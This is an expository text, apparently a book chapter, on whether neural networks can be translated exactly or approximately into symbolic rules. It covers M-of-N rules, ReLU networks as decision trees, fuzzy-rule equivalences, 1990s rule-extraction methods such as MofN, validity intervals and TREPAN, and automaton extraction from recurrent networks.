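How long an exact list has to be depends on what the rules are allowed to say. Suppose a unit has eleven inputs with weights of 1 and a threshold of 5.5. It fires in 1,024 of the 2,048 possible cases, and the single M-of-N rule "at least 6 of 11" describes it exactly. With plain "and" rules, one needs a rule for every choice of six inputs out of eleven, and there are

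11! / (6! × 5!) = 462

of them. No cleverer list of plain conjunctions is shorter. Consider a case in which exactly six inputs are present. A correct rule that covers this case must require all six, because otherwise it would also fire when only the five or fewer inputs it requires are present. It therefore covers no other case with exactly six inputs present, and there are 462 such cases. For "at least 11 of 21", the number is 352,716.

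Introducing intermediate terms of the form "at least k of the first j" is a compromise between one rule and 462. For example, at least 3 of the first 7 inputs are present if at least 3 of the first 6 are, or if at least 2 of the first 6 are and the seventh is too. Defining "at least 6 of the first 11" this way takes 66 rules, none with more than two conditions. The three descriptions are equivalent, and differ in length only because they use different terms.

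The same trade-off appears in binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all either +1 or −1. Each unit is exactly an M-of-N rule. An input adds 1 to the unit's total if it matches its weight and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. If m of the N inputs match, the total is m − (N − m) = 2m − N, so the unit fires whenever m is large enough. A binarised network with 1,000 units therefore becomes 1,000 M-of-N rules. Rewriting even one of these rules as plain conjunctions can take more than 10^234 of them, as it does for a unit that fires when at least 392 of the 784 pixels in a small black-and-white image match its weights. The M-of-N version is short, but after the first layer its conditions refer to other units (such as "unit 212 is on") instead of pixels.

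### Rectified linear units and decision trees

Many later networks replaced the threshold with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on its total if the total is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Its activation is a graded quantity, so a list of yes-or-no cases no longer suffices. But each unit is linear on either side of zero, and this is enough for an exact translation of a different kind. Take a network with two hidden units and the output

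y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂.

Its behaviour divides into three linear rules.

| Condition | Hidden units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | neither | y = 0 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | the first | y = s |
| s > 1 | both | y = 2 − s |

No rule covers the case where only the second unit is on, because a number greater than 1 is also greater than 0. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then s is 0, 1 or 2 and the output is 0, 1 or 0 respectively. On these inputs the network computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The three rules also cover every other pair of numbers. For example, the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1, although neither input is 1. "Exactly one of the two" therefore describes the network only at the four points where each input is 0 or 1.

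Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives the general construction. A decision tree arranges if-then rules as successive tests, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds an answer. The first test is whether the first hidden unit's total is positive, and the next tests check the layer's other units in the same way. Once these tests have established which units are on, the layer acts as a fixed table of weights, because the units that are off contribute nothing and the others pass on their totals unchanged. Multiplying that table by the next layer's weights gives "effective" weights that apply directly to the original input, so the next layer's units can also supply tests on that input. Each leaf holds a linear formula for the output. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, and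 to recurrent networks, which feed activations back in over time.

A network with d hidden ReLUs has a tree with up to 2^d leaves. As Aytekin points out, 64 units in the first layer alone give at least 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. Some branches are impossible, like the missing fourth row in the exclusive-or example, and can be removed without any loss. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x², using 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. The units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative total by 0.3 instead of replacing it with 0, but the same construction applies. Removing the impossible branches reduced the tree from 16 leaves to 5.

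| Range of x | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

These rules are exact up to rounding, and anyone who understands the task can read them. They show that the network did not learn the problem's symmetry, since its boundaries fall in different places on the two sides of zero. They also predict its mistakes. At x = 0 the output is −0.12, although no square is negative, and at x = 10 it is about 32 instead of 100. No rule in the table multiplies x by itself, because the network does not. An exact translation can therefore explain some of what a network does.

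This example is readable because the input is a single number, so every test checks whether x is above or below some value. With many inputs, each test compares a weighted sum of all of them with zero, and the tree is called oblique. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a fully connected network with ReLU hidden units and one linear or logistic output has an oblique tree that gives the same output for any input. A logistic output works for yes-or-no answers because it exceeds 0.5 exactly when its total exceeds 0. But a test on a weighted sum of 500 inputs is no easier to read than the unit it came from. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, describe their exact trees as "possibly too complex to understand" and use them to compute a score for how much each input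 contributes.

Monke and colleagues made the translation practical by building only the branches that at least one training example reaches. On three small data sets, their method's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. By extrapolation, a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The tree's outputs matched the network's to within the precision of the computer. However, the pruned tree is exact only in the regions that the training data reached. If a new input switches on a combination of units that never occurred in training, the tree has no branch for it until someone adds one. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method with a similar limit by design, since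 its goal is a tree equivalent to the network for a given set of decisions.

Lee and Jaakkola's *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) shows why the full tree is so much longer than the network. They built networks whose outputs are constant within each linear region of a ReLU network, and proved that these networks can represent the same functions as decision trees. M units can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share weights. Writing out the tree means copying those weights into every branch that uses them.

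Because of the copying, the tree also matches the network's mechanism poorly, even though its outputs are identical. Switching off one first-layer unit is a single change in the network, but in the full tree it can alter the formula at every leaf where that unit is on, which is half of the leaves. In the exclusive-or network, switching off the second hidden unit changes the last rule from 2 − s to s, but no single part of the tree corresponds to that unit.

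Aytekin claims in the abstract that "any neural network with any activation function" has an equivalent tree. But for smooth functions such as the logistic, the tree needs infinitely many branches at a single unit, a result that Aytekin concedes might not be useful. Replacing the curve with a few straight pieces makes the tree finite but no longer exact. The networks that Smolensky had in mind use graded activations, so they have no exact finite tree of this kind.

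### Logistic units and fuzzy rules

Smooth units have an exact translation into fuzzy rules instead. In a fuzzy rule, a condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1, and the conclusion counts in proportion. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, showed that a network with a layer of logistic hidden units is equivalent to a set of such rules, provided that a special connective, the interactive-or, joins the conditions. If f is the logistic function, then

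f(u + v) = f(u) ∗ f(v), where a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A degree a has odds of a/(1 − a), and the connective multiplies the odds of its conditions. The addition inside the unit thus corresponds to combining the evidence from the conditions.

The three-input unit from the first section, with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 and a threshold of 1.5, shows how this works. When A and B are present, each supports the conclusion to a degree of f(1.0), or 0.73. The threshold acts as a standing condition with a degree of f(−1.5), or 0.18. If C is absent, its degree is 0.5, which has odds of 1 and so doesn't change the result. Multiplying the odds gives 2.72 × 2.72 × 0.22, or about 1.65, which corresponds to a degree of 0.62, exactly the unit's activation. If C is present, its degree is 0.60 and the result rises to 0.71. The fuzzy rule therefore preserves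 the effect of C, which is lost in the rule "A and B".

The translation needs only one rule per hidden unit for each output, so the number of rules doesn't explode as it does with trees. But people have to accept a connective that behaves like neither "and" nor "or". Two conditions that each hold to a degree of 0.9 combine to 0.99, and two that hold to 0.1 combine to 0.01, so the result can be higher or lower than both. Conditions at 0.9 and 0.1 cancel out to 0.5. This is a sensible way to pool evidence, but a rule that joins 460 conditions with this connective is a row of weights in another notation.

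Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, proved a similar equivalence for a different kind of fuzzy rule base. Their later book, *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009), states that every standard network has an equivalent rule base of this type, and vice versa. Such results make it easy to insert existing knowledge into a network before training, but they do not guarantee that the rules extracted after training are easier to understand than the weights.

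### Do exact translations refute the subsymbolic hypothesis?

The proofs show that many networks can be described completely, formally and precisely in symbols. But Smolensky's reply about computer simulations, that their symbols name only activations and weights, applies here too. He called the question of which kind of machine can imitate which a "nonissue". He noted that people describe the past-tense network's task with words such as "go" and "went", while the network's features include "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". An exact rule about such features would have the form of a symbolic rule but not the vocabulary that the hypothesis is about.

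This reply could protect the hypothesis from any counterevidence, because a defender can always say that the terms in an exact set of rules are not the right concepts. To prevent this, researchers have to fix the list of concepts before they translate the network. Smolensky's definition makes that possible, since the relevant concepts are the ones people consciously use for the task. An experimenter could ask physicians which terms they use in a diagnosis, train a network on their cases and then look for exact rules in those terms. Finding such rules for many intuitive tasks would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

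The list of terms must allow some additions, because people learn new concepts. A fixed list would exclude even "at least 3 of the first 7 symptoms", which seems unreasonable. But if an analyst may add any term, "unit 212 is on" qualifies and the hypothesis is trivially false. A fair compromise is to admit a new term when it has a short definition in the old ones.

Every hidden unit in a feedforward network has an exact definition in terms of the inputs. If people have names for the inputs and outputs, an analyst can always replace the unnamed units with their definitions, though this makes the description longer. When the inputs are all yes-or-no, the description can be written as a lookup table. For a network that diagnoses influenza from eleven named symptoms, a table of 2,048 rows describes the outputs completely, formally and precisely in the physicians' own terms. The statement that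 such a network "does not admit" a conceptual-level description is therefore false if it concerns only outputs. The hypothesis can hold only if it excludes descriptions that are too long to use or requires the description to match the network's processing as well as its answers. A table for 100 symptoms would have more than 10^30 rows, and even the 2,048-row table does not show how the network reaches a diagnosis.

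ReLU networks also weaken the strong reading inside the network, because they show that nonlinearity by itself does not make an exact conceptual description impossible. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so an analyst with enough concept patterns can write exact conceptual laws for it one region at a time, as for a linear network. But there may be far too many regions, or people's concepts may supply too few patterns to name every part of the network's state.

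The remaining claim, which can be tested, is that for networks that learn intuitive tasks, the shortest exact description in task concepts is far longer than the list of weights. This is not true of every network, since the "6 of 11" unit needs only one rule if its inputs have names. Aytekin's tree for x² has 14 parameters and the network has 13. On another toy problem, separating two crescent-shaped groups of points, the tree has 39 parameters and the network has 15. Neither task has much to do with intuition, and two examples cannot show how the gap grows.

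Long translations are also weaker evidence for Smolensky's view than they seem. A tree with 2^64 branches shows that one method produces a long description, but it doesn't show that every exact description is long. The minimum of 462 is proven for plain conjunctions, but it no longer applies if rules can count how many conditions are true. Finding the shortest exact rule set is computationally hard in general, so a short one may exist that nobody has found.

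## How well did the rules extracted in the 1990s match their networks?

Most exact translations are too long to read, so engineers in the 1990s settled for short sets of rules that came close to the network and measured how close they came. Their methods for feedforward networks fall into two groups. Some read rules off each hidden and output unit and then combine them, which works only if the units behave in certain ways. Others ignore the individual units and relate the network's outputs directly to its inputs. (Researchers who worked on recurrent networks extracted finite state machines instead, which raises separate problems.)

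### M-of-N rules from networks with named units

Towell and Shavlik started with a network built from existing rules. A program called KBANN created a unit for each conclusion and gave large weights to the connections from its conditions. It also added weak connections from other inputs, so that training could bring in evidence the rules had missed. Backpropagation then adjusted the weights to fit a set of examples, and a procedure called MofN turned the trained network back into rules.

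One of their two tasks was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to start reading a gene. The initial rules, from the biological literature, required particular patterns about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene and a suitable twist ("conformation") of the DNA. They were so strict that they matched none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 examples. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that cells keep and the parts they cut out when making a protein. The initial rules for this task came from textbooks and were right 61% of the time.

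MofN works on one hidden or output unit at a time, in six steps.

1. It groups incoming connections that have similar weights.
2. It replaces each weight with the average of its group.
3. It removes groups that never decide whether the unit fires, either in principle or on any training example.
4. It freezes the weights and retrains the thresholds, to repair damage from the earlier steps.
5. It writes each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
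6. It replaces the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules, unless this would take more than five of them.

In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has three connections with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If its threshold is 11, two strong inputs make it fire because they add up to 12.2, but one strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5. The weak inputs therefore never affect whether the unit fires, and it can be written as the rule "2 of 3".

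The method assumes that hidden units' activations are close to 0 or 1, which a steeper version of the logistic function can more or less guarantee. It also assumes that the units keep their original meanings, which supply the names in the extracted rules. Under one extracted rule, a sequence is a promoter if "minus 10" and "minus 35" both hold, and each of these names refers to a hidden unit. If training had turned the "minus 10" unit into a detector of something else, the rules would still give the same outputs, but the name would be wrong, and neither fidelity nor accuracy would reveal the mistake. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found the meanings "usually" quite stable. They explained that meanings can shift a long way when the initial rules lack a term that the task requires, because training adapts existing units to fill the gap.

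MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections. One rule is that the "minus 35" pattern is present if at least three of five listed nucleotides (the letters of DNA) are in place. But five of the eight rules for this pattern and one other still contain numerical weights, such as 3.8 for each match with one list and −3.0 for each match with another. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network.

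The MofN rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. A rival method, SUBSET, which searches for combinations of connections that are enough to make a unit fire, reached 87% and 86% and needed more than 300 rules for each task. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods match the networks, because they come from training examples, which MofN also uses to decide which connections to remove. On new examples, Towell and Shavlik compared only accuracy, and found no statistically significant difference between the MofN rules and the networks on either task. For promoters, the MofN rules were also significantly more accurate than those from every other method they tried. For splice junctions, a standard program that learned rules directly from the data did about as well.

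### Validity intervals in a robot-arm network

Thrun wanted a method for networks whose hidden units have no names and take intermediate values. His validity interval analysis tests a proposed rule by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction. It gives each unit an interval that must contain its activation, then uses the weights to narrow the intervals step by step.

The three-input unit from the first section, with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 and a threshold of 1.5, illustrates a step. Suppose its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the proposed rule is "if A and B are both at least 0.9, the activation is above 0.5". The test starts by assuming that the activation is 0.5 or less, which means the total is at most 1.5. But A and B alone contribute at least 1.8, so the activation is at least 0.57. This contradicts the assumption and proves the rule for every input it covers.

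That step went forward, from the inputs to the unit. A backward step goes from the unit to its inputs. If the proposed rule requires only that A is at least 0.9, the unit's activation can be 0.5 or less only if B is at most 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. This narrows B's interval from 0–1 to 0–0.6 but produces no contradiction, so the rule remains unproven. If B were a hidden unit, its narrower interval would in turn restrict the units that feed it.

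The method never accepts a false rule, but it can fail to confirm a true one, because it handles each layer of weights separately. For example, the activations of two hidden units might always add up to 1. If each can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the intervals also allow both to be near 0 at once, which never happens. Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that the analysis treats the hidden units in a layer as if they acted independently. This is a serious limitation for distributed representations, in which much of the information lies in how the units vary together.

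Thrun applied the method to a network with five hidden units that had learned to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The rules had to separate safe joint settings from those that would drive the arm into the table. The program picked a random setting, confirmed the network's classification of it, and then widened the range of angles for as long as it could still prove the rule. One rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other joints. This rule covered 17.1% of all possible settings, and later rules covered much less.

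| Rules extracted | Share of joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun writes in the text that 11 rules cover more than half of the settings, which does not fit these figures.) The last 9,000 rules added about 0.0025 percentage points of coverage each. The gaps lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. Each rule covers a box-shaped region and the boundary is curved, so no finite number of such rules can fill the space. The rules are stated in joint angles, which people understand, and each holds for the network without exception. But nobody can read 10,000 rules, and they still leave almost a sixth of the settings uncovered.

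### TREPAN

TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik described in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, makes no assumptions about a network's hidden units because it doesn't examine them. It submits inputs to the trained network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that predicts them. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to learn from deeper in the tree, because every test divides those that remain. TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the tests so far and query the network about them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test, which can be an M-of-N condition.

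To keep the tree small, the program always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity covers only those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs and is right about 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but is right about half of them scores 0.05, so it comes first. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 tests per tree and measured the results on examples that neither the network nor TREPAN had seen.

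| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Party of members of Congress, from their votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

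The fourth column is for C4.5, a standard program that learned from the same data without a network. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. In his thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 tests and the minimum number of cases to 10,000. Fidelity improved on every task, most of all for promoters, where it reached 89.1%. He also added two harder tasks. Fidelity was 91.0%, with about 26 tests, for predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, and 89.3% for diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where the trees imitated groups of 20 networks.

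Craven also tried MofN on ordinary networks, whose hidden units had no established meanings. He changed the training to encourage the weights to form clusters, but this made little difference for promoters. MofN's fidelity on new promoter examples was 89.3%, compared with 91.7% for TREPAN on the same networks. Hidden units therefore do not need established meanings for the rules to match a network's outputs fairly closely. These meanings matter for understanding the rules, because a rule from an ordinary network can identify a hidden unit only by number.

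| Method and task | What it requires of hidden units | Size of the description | Match with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MofN, networks built from rules | activations near 0 or 1, stable meanings | 9 rules for promoters | 99% (promoters) and 93% (splice junctions) of training examples |
| MofN, ordinary networks, promoters | activations near 0 or 1 | 8 rules with about 120 conditions | 89% of new examples |
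| Validity intervals, robot arm | activation rises steadily with the total input | 10,000 rules | proven for 84% of joint settings, no answer for the rest |
| TREPAN, four tasks in the article | nothing | 9 to 12 tests | 86% to 96% of new examples |

The figures in the last column cannot be ranked against each other, because some measure agreement on training examples, some agreement on new examples, and some coverage of a space. The networks and most of the tasks also differ.

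### Where the rules and the networks disagreed

Even agreement on new examples needs a baseline. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most examples even if they have nothing else in common, simply because both are usually right. The published accuracies show how much agreement to expect if the errors of network and tree were unrelated. For promoters it is

0.906 × 0.876 + 0.094 × 0.124 ≈ 0.81,

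so the measured fidelity of 85.7% is only about five points better than that. The figures also show how often the tree repeated the network's mistakes. Tree and network disagreed on 14.3% of promoter examples, and the network was 3.0 points more accurate. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. It follows that the network alone was right on 8.65% of the examples and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree repeated only about 40% of its errors. The same calculation for all four tasks gives the following.

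| Task | Expected agreement if errors were unrelated | Measured fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 72% | 94% | 90% |
| Promoters | 81% | 86% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 87% | 92% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 84% | 96% | 83% |

By this measure, the trees for heart disease and voting captured what was specific to their networks. The promoter trees captured much less of it, despite a fidelity of 86%.

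Towell and Shavlik reported the same pattern directly. The MofN rules agreed with a promoter network on 98% of the training examples it got right, but on only 10% of those it got wrong. (These two figures cannot average to the 99% given for all examples, so one of them must be slightly off.) For splice junctions, the figures were 95% and 31%. The rules were therefore a poor guide to the networks' mistakes, which are often what a user most needs to know about.

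Craven looked more closely at the disagreements in two networks that other researchers had trained for their own purposes. One controlled the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. It estimated the long-term value of stopping at a floor and of continuing, and chose the option with the higher estimate. A tree with four tests made the same choice in 89% to 92% of cases, depending on the traffic. Nearly all the disagreements occurred where the network's two estimates were almost equal. The other network predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five tests predicted the same direction as the network on only about 80% of days, but trading on the tree's predictions would have produced nearly the same overall profits. Craven thought this was because many of the network's predictions were close to zero, and the tree missed small fluctuations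 around zero but captured the large movements.

Fidelity counts a disagreement over a near tie the same as one over a clear decision, so in these two cases it makes the trees look worse than they were. But the elevator tree outputs only "stop" or "continue" and loses the network's estimates of how much better one is than the other. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for close cases.

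### Explaining the network or learning about the data

Correcting a network's mistakes is a fault in extracted rules if they are meant to describe the network, but not if they are meant to make accurate predictions. Zhou's *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?* (2004) argues that researchers had confused these two aims. They usually judged rules by criteria from Andrews and colleagues, which included both fidelity and accuracy. But when the network is wrong about an example, the rules can't match both the network and the truth, and rules that always match the network can be no more accurate than it is. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He had seen it in his own work, where one setting of an algorithm gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy and another gave the reverse.

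Zhou's solution, which Bewley later adopted, was to separate two kinds of rule extraction. Extraction "using" a network aims to produce a readable model of the data and needs accuracy, while extraction "for" a network aims to understand the network itself and needs fidelity. Zhou considered the first aim the main one. He cited six studies, including Towell and Shavlik's, that had found that rules can do better on new examples than the network they came from.

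The articles of the 1990s mix the two aims. Craven and Shavlik defined their task as describing how the network classifies, but they also cited as an advantage that their trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. Towell and Shavlik wanted both to understand the network and to improve on the biologists' rules. Their promoter rules dropped the conditions about the twist of the DNA, which Towell and Shavlik took as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had supposed. That conclusion is about DNA, so it would hold even if the rules misdescribed the network, as long as they classified DNA accurately.

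Towell and Shavlik also tested MofN on artificial problems with a known correct rule. They damaged the rule, built a network from the damaged version, and counted how many training examples it took to get all 432 possible cases right. On the problems the network could learn, the extracted rules reached this point with fewer examples than the network in all but one condition. The network had picked up accidental patterns through its many weak connections, and MofN removed them. This removes noise for someone studying the data, but it also leaves out part of what the network learned.

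However, the dilemma does not justify most of the mismatch. In the four TREPAN tasks, the tree was right in only 27% to 40% of its disagreements with the network. In the rest of these disagreements, it lost both fidelity and accuracy.

### Did distributed codes make the rules worse?

None of these experiments measured how distributed a network's hidden code was and compared the result with fidelity, so they cannot show whether distributed coding explains the poor match. The size of Craven's networks gives a hint, though it is a poor substitute for that measurement. His protein-coding networks all had 40 hidden units, the largest number he tried, and TREPAN's fidelity in the thesis was 94.1%. The promoter networks had fewer than ten on average, yet fidelity was five percentage points lower. They had 228 inputs and one output, and the average numbers of units and weights that Craven lists for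 them are consistent only if four of the ten networks had no hidden units. A network without hidden units has no hidden code, so distributed coding is unlikely to be the whole reason for the poor match. Part of the reason may be that a small tree cannot easily express a weighted sum of 228 inputs.

Researchers at the time nevertheless saw distributed codes as a central obstacle to reading networks unit by unit. Like Thrun, Craven warned that a single hidden unit often has no clear meaning in the task, so a rule for it may describe fragments of several ideas. He added that extracting rules unit by unit produces more rules as the network grows, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

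Some researchers responded by training networks that are easier to read. Thrun objected that this would exclude most existing networks and discourage the distributed representations that many researchers credited for good generalisation. Craven objected that a network trained in a special way may learn something different, so reading it leaves the original problem unsolved. Both preferred methods that bypass the hidden units, but these methods describe only the relation between inputs and outputs. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

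These methods became less prominent as networks grew to millions of weights and began to take raw pixels or text as input. An M-of-N rule about individual pixels means little to a reader, even if it is faithful. Many researchers turned to scoring how much each part of an input contributes to a particular decision, or to fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input. Others looked inside the network again, for meaningful patterns of activation across many units. Researchers still use TREPAN's basic idea of training a small tree to imitate a larger model.

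## Do recurrent networks contain the automata extracted from them?

Nobody knows the true rule for recognising a promoter, so an error in the extracted rules could come from the extraction or from the network. But researchers trained recurrent networks on artificial languages whose exact rules they knew, so they could check separately whether a network had learned the rule and whether extraction recovered it.

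### Automata and recurrent networks

The rule is a finite automaton, or finite state machine. It has a list of states, a start state, an output for each state, and a transition for each pair of state and input symbol. The parity automaton determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches when it reads a 1 and stays where it is when it reads a 0. Given 1011, it moves through odd, odd, even and odd. A language is regular if some automaton outputs "yes" for exactly the strings in it.

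A recurrent network also reads a string one symbol at a time, but its state is a vector of activations, h. Each new state depends on the previous state and the current symbol x,

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

and the network's answer depends on its state after the last symbol. The activations vary continuously, so nothing in this equation forces the network to settle on a small number of states.

A hypothetical network with a single unit can compute parity. Its activation s starts at 0, and f is the logistic function. When the network reads a 0, s becomes f(w(s − 0.5)). When it reads a 1, s becomes f(−w(s − 0.5)). The answer is "odd" if s ends above 0.5. With w = 10, the first 1 takes s from 0 to 0.993, a second 1 takes it back to 0.007, and a 0 leaves it almost unchanged. The activation is always below 0.01 or above 0.99, so "even" and "odd" are natural names for these two ranges.

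*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that every network run on a digital computer is trivially a finite automaton, because the computer stores activations with limited precision. As with threshold units, that automaton is usually far too large to read, so researchers look for a much smaller one.

### Extraction by dividing the activation space

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks on strings labelled by whether they belonged to a small regular language, and extracted its rules during or after training. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes a version of the extraction in detail.

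1. It divides each unit's range into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells for N units.
2. Starting from the network's initial state, it feeds in each possible symbol and records which cell the network lands in.
3. Every new cell becomes a state of the automaton. The search continues from the first activation vector that reached the cell, and stops when no new cells turn up.
4. A standard algorithm then minimises the automaton by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

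In Omlin and Giles's worked example, the language is all strings without three 0s in a row. Dividing the range of each of two units into three intervals gives nine cells, and the search visits six of them. Minimisation reduces these six to four states, which record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or already contains three in a row.

For their main experiment, they generated a random automaton with ten states and made training sets of between 50 and 1,000 of the shortest strings. They trained 25 networks with eight state units on each set. From each network they extracted an automaton for every q from 2 to 10, and they discarded any automaton that misclassified a training string. The table shows the average error on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

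| Training strings | Network | Smallest remaining automaton | Other remaining automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training strings, the smallest automaton was almost perfect and clearly more accurate than its network, but this limits its fidelity to the network. Each string has only two possible answers, so if the automaton is wrong on 0.02% of strings and the network on 4.59%, they must disagree on about 4.6%. Omlin and Giles also selected the automaton by its fit to the training data, not to the network. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction "using" a network.

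The networks did better on short strings, with an error of 0.84% for lengths up to 15. Omlin and Giles's companion paper, *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), attributes such failures to smooth units, which make the network's representation of the automaton's states unstable as the string gets longer. A limitivist could say that the network approaches the automaton as strings get shorter.

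The parity network shows how a correct automaton can be extracted from an unstable network. If w is 3 instead of 10, every symbol brings the activation closer to 0.5. After ten symbols it is 0.479 for "even" and 0.521 for "odd". With exact arithmetic the network would still classify every string correctly, but rounding on an ordinary computer would erase the difference between these two values well before 200 symbols.

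We can divide the range of s into three equal cells. From the start at 0, reading a 0 leads to 0.18, in the same cell, and reading a 1 leads to 0.82, in the third cell. From 0.82, a 0 leads to 0.72, also in the third cell, and a 1 leads to 0.28, back in the first. The search has found no other cells, so it stops with the correct two-state automaton. But after any three symbols the activation is 0.34 or 0.66. Both values lie in the middle cell, for which the automaton has no state, and the network never leaves that cell. The search misses this because it explores each cell only from the first activation that reached it. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise noted that researchers can extract a correct automaton from a network known to do badly on long strings.

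### Kolen's objection

The computer scientist John Kolen thought that automata extracted from recurrent networks could be illusions. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) starts from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Dividing a network's state space into cells of equal size ignores this definition.

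His first example is a network with three state units and no input, which outputs A if the first unit's activation is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region in which the network's activity stays. A cell containing the ball would count as one state, although its points lead to different outputs. Smaller cells only delay the split, because nearby points in a network of this kind move apart exponentially. The extracted automaton therefore appears to choose its transitions at random, although the network is deterministic.

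Kolen's second example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. Each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. No finite automaton can describe the set of all such sequences, because it would have to count r's without limit. Describing them requires a context-free grammar, the next level up in the standard hierarchy of languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the sequences require a context-sensitive grammar, one level higher. Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions, not from the wheel.

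This example is less damaging than it looks, for two reasons. First, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different left-right sequences, and Kolen gets an unlimited language only by pooling the sequences of wheels with different speeds. Second, changing the regions changes what counts as the wheel's output, but in a network trained to accept or reject strings, the task fixes the output and the observer chooses only how to divide the hidden states.

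That choice matters, however. Omlin and Giles extracted three different minimised automata from one network, with q equal to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. But an experimenter can test which of them, if any, is right. Automata that accept different languages classify at least one string differently, and the experimenter can give that string to the network. Each regular language has only one minimal automaton, so at most one of the three can match the network on all strings. Kolen's objection is therefore strongest when the network's language is not regular and no automaton matches. He conceded that the network's actual dynamics may not matter to an engineer who wants only an automaton and will throw the network away.

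### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, developed a theory of when networks do behave as automata. If a network gives the same answers as an automaton on all strings, even when noise shifts its state slightly after every symbol, then its state space must contain a region for each of the automaton's states. These regions do not overlap. Each is closed (it includes its boundary) and has an interior, so it is more than a scatter of isolated points. From any point in a region, the network produces the same outputs as the automaton does from the corresponding state.

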